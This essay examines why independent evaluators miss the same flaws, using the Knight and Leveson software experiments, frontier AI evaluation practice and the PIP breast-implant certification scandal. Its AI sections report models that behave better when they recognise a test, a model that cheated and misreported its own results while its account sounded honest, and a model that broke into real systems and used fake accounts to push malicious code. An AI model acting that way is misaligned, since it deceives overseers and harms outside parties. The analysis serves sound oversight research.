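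Mixing methods can also increase shared misses if one method is much weaker than the other. The railway faults included one type that readers missed far more often than testers. It made up a quarter of the planted faults, but Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if it made up half, two testers would do slightly better than the mixed pair. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini added that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Using different evaluators will probably help, but a regulator shouldn't assume that they will share fewer misses than they would if their misses were independent, unless it has measured how they perform.

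### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the best-known test of independence, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

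Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university can't explain them all.

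Some of the mistakes came from ordinary gaps in mathematical knowledge. To check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well, since the students could make the same mistake without copying it.

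Still, when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. But Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in a 2001 review that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. So a regulator choosing between one particular evaluator and three others can't assume that the three are more reliable.

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them as coursework without a common development standard, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults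 found before acceptance was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA study had not reported how often that happened. The UCLA study's 64-page specification had also dictated some of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities that also found that failures were not independent.

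The reply is convincing on independence, particularly because of the NASA study. The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code may not resemble industrial software, but they had no evidence that professionals would make fewer shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than their critics suggested. They said their result might not extend beyond this one program, and that N-version programming could still be useful.

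*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems in place of the students. The study used five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs written by different tools in different languages failed on the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

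Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting could not remove failures shared by two programs in a trio, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that AI-written programs don't eliminate correlated failures, though they make it much cheaper to produce many versions. Evaluators who use AI systems to write their tests or grade the answers could end up with shared errors in the same way.

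### Where AI evaluation may not fit the formulas

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that evaluators are a random sample from a large population and work separately. But there are few evaluators of frontier models, and those in the international network develop methods together. If two of them use the same test questions, their misses on a given flaw will be correlated even if all flaws are equally hard to find, and the formula will understate the risk. Contact between evaluators can also reduce shared misses, for example when one reads another's report and tests what it left out.

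The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random, in fixed proportions, but attackers choose their inputs. In the example with easy and hard flaws, nine in ten of the flaws that get past two evaluators are hard ones, but these may not be hard to find for an attacker with more time or different methods. One attacker who finds such a flaw can tell thousands of others how to use it. The average chance that a flaw causes harm in ordinary use may therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

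Miss probabilities from one generation of models may not apply to the next, because the flaws change. A model that can work unsupervised for a week, for example, can fail in ways that a chatbot can't. A frontier model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would for a customer. The missile programs couldn't do this, and the formulas don't account for it. If a model hides a flaw this way from every evaluator, θ is close to 1 for that flaw, whichever evaluators the regulators choose.

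The calculations also treat every evaluation as either finding a flaw or missing it. But an evaluator may find a weakness and call it minor, or describe it accurately to a regulator who clears the model anyway. Adding evaluators does little to prevent such errors if regulators all apply the same mistaken standard to the reports they read.

The last difficulty is checking that evaluators are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption where the required failure rates are extremely low. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, confirming that no more than one flaw in 100,000 is missed by all five evaluators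 would take about 460,000 known flaws, none missed by all five. Confirming a rate of no more than 5 per cent would take about 90. Evaluators could plausibly plant 90 flaws in test models and count how many they all miss, but that would show only how well they find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

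## Why evaluators of frontier models miss the same things

Researchers have not measured how often evaluators of frontier models miss the same things, but they have documented how much the evaluators have in common, including terms of access, tests and some friends. This overlap doesn't prove that shared misses have a common cause, because evaluators with much in common can still miss different things. There is fairly good evidence that the AI systems that grade tests make some of the same mistakes, and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. For the other possible causes, the overlap is real, but its effect on errors is mostly a plausible guess.

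### Few evaluators

Developers usually publish a *system card*, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, when they release the model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to its evaluator and to that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 by outside evaluators, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test.

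The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would leave out a confidential government test. It also counts citations, which gives a routine set of quiz questions the same weight as a month spent trying to get a model to design a pathogen. Although the mapping shows who does the testing, it doesn't show what they miss.

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, applies its methods across several AI companies. Its *Updates* list pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one evaluator makes the four companies easier to compare, but if its method misses a risk, all four will look safer than they are, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

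A report can also name more evaluators than actually tested the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the three joint tests that the international network of government institutes has published. In each one, the institutes that led the test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, for example, Singapore and Britain led the main testing and analysis. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model.

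Kenya's tasks may well have revealed problems that the others would not have thought of, but they could not have revealed a mistake in how Singapore or Britain ran the models. In the 2024 exercise, by contrast, Singapore's low mathematics score came to light because three institutes had each run the test themselves. A regulator reading a joint report therefore needs to know which institutes ran the model and which designed the test.

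### What developers let evaluators see

Many evaluators can only do *black-box* testing, in which they send a model requests and read its answers. They cannot inspect its internal workings or the records of its training. If a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase, a black-box tester will see the misbehavior only by happening to use that phrase. If the developer trained the model on questions that resemble the test, the tester sees a good score but cannot find out why.

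Every evaluator is likely to face these limits because the developer sets them. A developer that gives one evaluator four weeks will probably not give the next one six months, so separate evaluators in the five-country case might all have settled on the same short sessions.

The limits on outside evaluators are well documented. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use, and that developers who grant more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting details about their models and demanding results on very short deadlines. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the companies' internal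 safeguards are good enough.

It is harder to show that these limits make evaluators miss flaws, but METR's list of work includes two examples. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Customers cannot use these monitoring systems, so every evaluator without inside access would have missed the vulnerabilities.

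Giving an evaluator more access does not always give regulators more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, used extensive non-public data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. But no regulator that has only the public version can check how METR got from the evidence to those conclusions.

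### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An evaluation can be accurate and still mislead regulators if it examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion about a whole system drawn from examining only one part or a simplified version of it.

An evaluator's report can be right about the system the evaluator tested but not apply to the one customers use. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in a plain chat window and correctly finds that it cannot break into a company's network. The developer then sells the model with a web browser, a place to run code and a memory that lasts for weeks, and with these tools the model may be able to break in. Or suppose the evaluator tests the model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but a large customer gets a version without the filter.

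Evaluators can also be wrong about the company. A thief who steals a well-behaved model can strip out its safeguards, so a finding that the model behaves well offers little assurance if the developer's security is poor. A developer may also use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a model can still cause harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers get. An evaluator could therefore have tested the released product thoroughly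 and judged it safe without learning about these break-ins.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an audit covered. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely more on what the company tells them than they would at higher levels, and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. If most evaluators work at the lowest level, they probably leave out many of the same things, although nobody seems to have counted how often this has led them to clear a model wrongly. But in a wider audit, an auditor who spends a month on a company's security, staffing and decision-making has less time to test its models.

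### The same tests, software and graders

A single evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The four break-ins are therefore not independent evidence about Claude's behaviour, because they all depended on the same supplier's faulty set-up. Somebody could notice this shared fault because it caused real harm. If a supplier's software instead made models look weaker than they are, every evaluator using it would report reassuring results, and there would be no victim to complain.

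Anthropic's search for such incidents also went wrong at first. It used AI agents to look for test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the agents had missed a batch, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct in its own transcripts, a larger search by Claude could overlook it too.

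Evaluators also share *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks that they and developers use to compare models. Once the questions are public, a developer can deliberately or accidentally train a model to do well on them without making it better at anything else. Every evaluator using the benchmark then gets the same inflated score. One possible remedy is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market of developers, customers, funders and a regulator. Secret benchmarks brought scores closer to what users experienced in most cases, but further away in a few. The simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets.

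The best measurements of shared error are of language models, which evaluators often use to grade other models' answers because no human team could read millions of transcripts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

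Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more of the same mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures. An evaluator that uses a leading OpenAI model instead of Claude to grade Claude may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied grading more directly. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper measures similarity after removing the agreement expected from accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them on this measure. The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

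Much of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer, and grading a long transcript for signs of deception is a different task. Some support comes from outside multiple-choice tests. The 2026 repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment found that programs written by different AI tools failed together far more often than they would by chance. Neither kind of study measures how often two AI graders overlook the same dangerous behaviour. Evaluators could measure that fairly cheaply by hiding known examples of misconduct among ordinary transcripts and giving the same set to several graders.

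### Models that recognise a test

Some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests did something similar, although engineers had programmed them to. A model's ability to recognise a test is usually called *evaluation awareness*. It is harmless if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Anthropic tries to measure whether its own models behave differently when they think they are being tested. An investigator examines each transcript of a behavioural test with tools that reveal some of the model's internal activity, and a judge then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post,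 compares the results. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

These figures measure how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse. A model might be more careful because it suspects someone is watching, or more reckless because it thinks nothing in the test is real. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The complaint is fair, since a regulator can't correct a result without knowing which way it is wrong.

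A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

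Fable 5.2 also did very well on a wider set of such traps, cheating in about 10 per cent of attempts on average, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 per cent. peralice began to wonder whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But in attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. Its account of its work seemed so honest that peralice, skimming these attempts, first thought the grader was wrong. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses that nobody had planted as a trap. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the exact percentages may not hold up. It still shows how a model could impress every evaluator who sets traps and go on cheating elsewhere.

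Adding evaluators that use similar tests would not correct this. Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of ordinary tasks but only 7 per cent of tasks that look like tests. If five evaluators each run 200 trials that look like tests, each will report a rate of about 7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Pooling their 1,000 trials would shrink the margin to about 1.6 points, but the estimate would still be about 7 per cent. Regulators would have five evaluators agreeing on a figure far below the rate in ordinary tasks.

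A single evaluator could miss less with tasks that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or with records of the model's work for real customers. Both are hard to get without the developer's help. As models improve, they may also detect tests that earlier models did not, so a method that worked last year could begin to fail without anyone noticing.

Even two capable evaluators studying the same behaviour may not agree on its cause. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic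 both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tried. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Regulators can take some comfort from the lower attack rate if better training caused it, but if the models attacked less because they recognised the test, the rate may reveal little about how they behave outside tests.

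### Shared training, contacts and beliefs

Evaluation staff often know one another and the people whose work they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR deserves some credit for disclosing these ties, as Gyges acknowledges.

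Even honest evaluators with no conflicts of interest, financial or otherwise, may miss the same things if they learned the subject in the same places. They may worry about the same dangers, trust the same methods and find the same arguments convincing. If most of them expect a dangerous model to do something sudden and dramatic, few will look for one that does slightly worse work on certain projects for months.

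There is good evidence that evaluators are in contact with one another, but apparently nobody has studied whether this makes them miss the same flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI systems, though the paper says that its authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Contact can also help evaluators, since someone who finds a fault in a popular test can warn the others. Keeping evaluators apart would not guarantee that they make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately at two universities and still got the same geometry wrong.

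METR's record is also evidence against the simplest worry, that evaluators just approve what their friends have written. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR's agreement must therefore have rested partly on something other than the report's argument, such as its own background beliefs about what the models could do, which another evaluator might well share.

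### METR's October 2026 review

Several of these causes appear together in METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section of the report argues that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

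Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document they were reviewing. They call the review relatively lightweight and began it before Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would get much deeper access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

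Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

That doubt is well founded because they were reading Anthropic's account of its own tests. If a model had recognised those tests and behaved well, the account would have contained the same good results whether or not the model was safe. METR had already raised this possibility in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might weaken the evidence that the model was aligned (METR, 2026). Even a very sceptical second reviewer of the August document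 would have had the same results to work from.

A second reviewer would probably also have believed that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which was the belief that most persuaded METR. That belief may well be correct, but models' abilities are changing every few months, and every evaluator who relied on the belief would need to notice when it stopped being true.

The public version of the report left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report's finding about the monitoring could therefore have misled every regulator that relied on the public version. Officials would have needed METR's review to correct their opinion, and Anthropic had the power to stop METR from publishing it.

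METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the same document, and its disagreement was more specific. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot prove that access made the difference. Still, a regulator can act on knowing whether a company has crossed its own threshold, and an evaluator who reads only the company's report would have difficulty finding that out.

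## When the evaluator checks documents and not the product: breast implants in Europe

An evaluator that works from a company's own documents can read them correctly and still be wrong about the product. This happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, while the German assessor TÜV Rheinland kept certifying its factory. The implants had reached women in dozens of countries by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

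### How one certificate opened the European market

European governments did not approve breast implants before sale. Under the 1993 directive then in force, the manufacturer hired a *notified body*, usually a private company designated by one member state to assess medical devices. If the notified body was satisfied, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the European Union. A manufacturer could choose any notified body in Europe, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a review by the French device regulator Afssaps and the health ministry. PIP, a manufacturer on the French Mediterranean coast, chose one in Cologne.

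For the riskiest devices, which included breast implants from 2003 onward, the notified body examined the design file, which described the product and its materials. It also audited the quality system, the procedures meant to make every unit match the design, and then returned about once a year. The manufacturer had to declare any change in raw materials, so the system relied on PIP to report its own fraud.

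National regulators could step in once a device was on sale, but they saw little of the notified bodies' work. The directive did not require notified bodies to send their audit reports to regulators, and Afssaps never received TÜV's annual reports on PIP.

### Early warnings from other inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in May 2000, while tightening its rules for saline (salt water) implants. It found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice, according to TradeArabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011). In a warning letter that June, the FDA called PIP's saline implants "adulterated" and said the faults might be symptoms of serious underlying problems in the company's manufacturing and quality assurance.

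European authorities do not seem to have acted on the letter. It was public, but Afssaps says the French health authorities knew nothing about it at the time. In AFP's *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011), an FDA spokeswoman could not confirm whether anyone had shared the findings with France. When PIP described its position in America to Afssaps in September 2001, it left out the inspection and the letter.

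The letter would have given European regulators a reason to doubt the quality system that TÜV had certified in 1997. It would not have exposed the fraud, because it concerned a different product and investigators later dated the use of unapproved gel to October 2002. Separate rules kept PIP's silicone implants off the general American market. The United States had restricted silicone implants since 1992, and when it let manufacturers sell them again in 2006, it required an approval backed by clinical studies, which PIP never obtained.

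Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 because safety data were missing, and lifted the suspension four months later when PIP supplied more. In June 2001 its inspectors visited the factory and found several serious faults, including weak quality assurance for raw materials.

That August, Afssaps told PIP to stop selling implants washed in a disinfectant that its maker advised against using on implants. PIP replied with a summary of a TÜV audit that had found no specific risks. On 22 August, Australia's regulator wrote that it suspected a problem with PIP's quality assurance. The next day, Afssaps dropped its plan to suspend sales. It had concluded that the washing process matched the file behind the CE mark, and TÜV agreed.

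TÜV's opinion may not have been decisive, since Afssaps also had laboratory results from PIP and kept asking about the disinfectant for months. Still, the notified body's approval somewhat reassured Afssaps, even though it had evidence of its own. PIP then answered the inspectors' criticisms to Afssaps's satisfaction, and samples of its implants passed their tests. Afssaps did not inspect the factory again for almost nine years.

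### The missing gel

The approved gel came from a supplier, Nusil. PIP's purchases of it fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained Nusil gel, as many as in the previous three years combined. These figures come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

PIP removed the unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records but did not falsify the figures for Nusil. An auditor could therefore have found the problem by comparing the gel bought with the implants made. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009 and did not notice the gap.

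TÜV argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to separate one gel from the many other materials PIP bought and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said this made sense only if they already suspected something. That is a reasonable defence for missing a small shortfall, but a much weaker one for missing a year with no purchases at all, which the court called an obvious anomaly. The court added that TÜV could have confirmed the substitution by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

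TÜV audited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never ordered an examination of the implants themselves. The French courts found that PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was due.

The auditors had also found other faults. The summary of a second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes significant and recurring problems with sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary played these problems down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and gradually grew closer to the company. More documents would not have helped, because the auditors were already discounting the faults they found.

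### How the ruptures exposed the fraud

Surgeons eventually noticed a problem that the auditors had missed. PIP had told Afssaps that its implants would last at least ten years, but the ruptures that surgeons reported in 2009 had occurred after two to eight years, most often between three and five. Afssaps found that incidents had become 2.8 times as frequent between 2006 and 2009.

Incident reports gave little warning, and much of it came late. Afssaps had received only 140 reports about PIP's silicone implants between 2001 and the end of 2009. TÜV told the French courts that the implants' cumulative rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04 per cent, about average for silicone implants. But a low reported rate can mean that surgeons are not reporting ruptures. After Afssaps exposed the fraud, it heard about more ruptures, many of which had happened in 2008 and 2009.

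In late 2009, a surgeon's warning and a tip-off led Afssaps to summon PIP to a meeting. PIP blamed the extra incidents on higher sales. Afssaps asked for details of PIP's raw materials, found that some of the answers did not match, and sent inspectors in March 2010. The inspectors discovered the fraud on the second day.

PIP had received notice of that inspection too, because Afssaps did not yet suspect fraud. The inspection succeeded anyway, which complicates the case for surprise visits. The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit by TÜV would necessarily have exposed the substitution, but Afssaps doubted that one would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. Afssaps had an interest in saying so, as it had not inspected the factory since 2001. The successful inspectors had spent three months asking what was in the implants, and they arrived with a specific question about why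 the implants were breaking.

By then PIP had sold its silicone implants in 71 countries. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010 and that there were about 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America. Some women may not have known that PIP had made their implants, because companies such as Rofil in the Netherlands sold them under their own brands.

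About 30,000 of the women were in France, and more than half had their implants removed. By 2015 the French authorities had counted 7,500 women with a leak, inflammation or other problem. The gel may not have caused all of these problems, since other brands of implant also fail. But laboratory tests found that nearly all of PIP's gels did not meet the specification, and the four that Afssaps tested for irritation all irritated rabbits' skin. France's cancer institute found no evidence that the implants carried a higher risk of cancer than other brands.

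The CE mark had let PIP sell throughout the EU, but each country decided for itself how to respond to the French warning of March 2010. Most did little until late 2011, largely because they had received no incident reports of their own.

### What the courts required of TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

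The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that their work exists to protect patients, but it left the question of when patients could claim compensation to national law.

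Under this standard, the duty to investigate begins with evidence, but a notified body that never examines devices or invoices is unlikely to find any. The French courts partly solved this problem by treating what the auditors had already seen as evidence. Since the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing, the missing gel was a reason to investigate further. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (van Leeuwen, 2017) notes that national courts had already disagreed about how much notified bodies must check.

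The French litigation began earlier and has not ended. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In a separate group of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove they had received the certified model.

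In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that both TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary were at fault, but it left open the date from which they were responsible. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for sales from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris appeal court had held it responsible only from September 2006, although the purchasing records already looked wrong in 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates and sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

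No final ruling from Lyon appears to be public, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that the losing side could appeal again. The criminal courts did recognise TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, as TÜV stresses, but that doesn't excuse its failure to make checks that could have exposed the fraud.

In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 of the women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The prospect of paying thousands of such claims gives notified bodies a strong reason to be careful, although that prospect came more than a decade too late to protect PIP's patients.

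The Cour de cassation also ruled that women and distributors outside the EU could claim compensation, because the CE mark had given users there confidence in the implants too. An evaluator can therefore owe money to people in countries that never designated it and had no say in how it worked.

### Finding a lenient assessor

Journalists have shown that a manufacturer looking for a lenient notified body could find one. British reporters invented a hip implant with a dangerous design, and a Dutch journalist presented a net for mandarin oranges as a surgical mesh. In both cases, some notified bodies were willing to approve the product. Nothing in the French judgments suggests, however, that PIP chose TÜV because it expected an easy audit.

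These stings show why a strict assessor offers limited protection when applicants can go elsewhere, although they do not show how many real manufacturers shopped around. In the earlier example of five independent evaluators that each miss 10 per cent of flawed products, a manufacturer able to try all five could get about 41 per cent of its flawed products approved. Adding evaluators raises that share unless a refusal by one binds the others.

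### Stricter rules and fewer assessors

The European Commission responded in 2013 by recommending that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits in addition to their usual assessments. In the recommendation, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, it acknowledged that notified bodies differed in their behavior and in how they interpreted the rules. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* later reported that the *Schmitt* ruling had created uncertainty over whether such audits were still needed.

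A 2017 EU regulation removed most of that doubt for later devices. It requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. It also provides for joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help examine a notified body before its home country designates it. This makes it harder for one lax national authority to let a weak assessor into the European market.

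The stricter rules also reduced the number of assessors, because every notified body had to qualify again and many did not. Manufacturers faced long waits for certificates. The EU has since postponed the deadlines for some older devices to the end of 2028, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. The French medical journal Prescrire warned in 2023 that notified bodies' stronger powers would take several years to have an effect. The reform has therefore caused these delays well before Europe can tell how much safer devices have become.

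The Medical Device Single Audit Program also lets one audit serve several countries, but its members (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States) supervise the auditors together. TÜV answered mainly to the German authorities that had designated it. If TÜV had audited PIP under such a programme in 2001, the American and Australian regulators would have been among its supervisors. Both already had reason to distrust PIP and might have asked why TÜV was satisfied.

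Even so, the programme audits quality systems, as TÜV did, so all five regulators could have been satisfied without anyone opening an implant.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers have a similar weakness, because the developer chooses the auditor and the auditor need not test a model. Illinois improves on the European arrangement in that outsiders will at least see a redacted copy of each report.

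AI auditors could also make the kind of comparison that TÜV's auditors missed. They could check whether customers are using the model version in the safety report, or whether the computing power a company has bought roughly matches the training it has declared. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as spare capacity, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask. These checks work best with records from someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider, because the developer would find them harder to manipulate. PIP, for example, would have found it harder to manipulate Nusil's sales figures than its own records.

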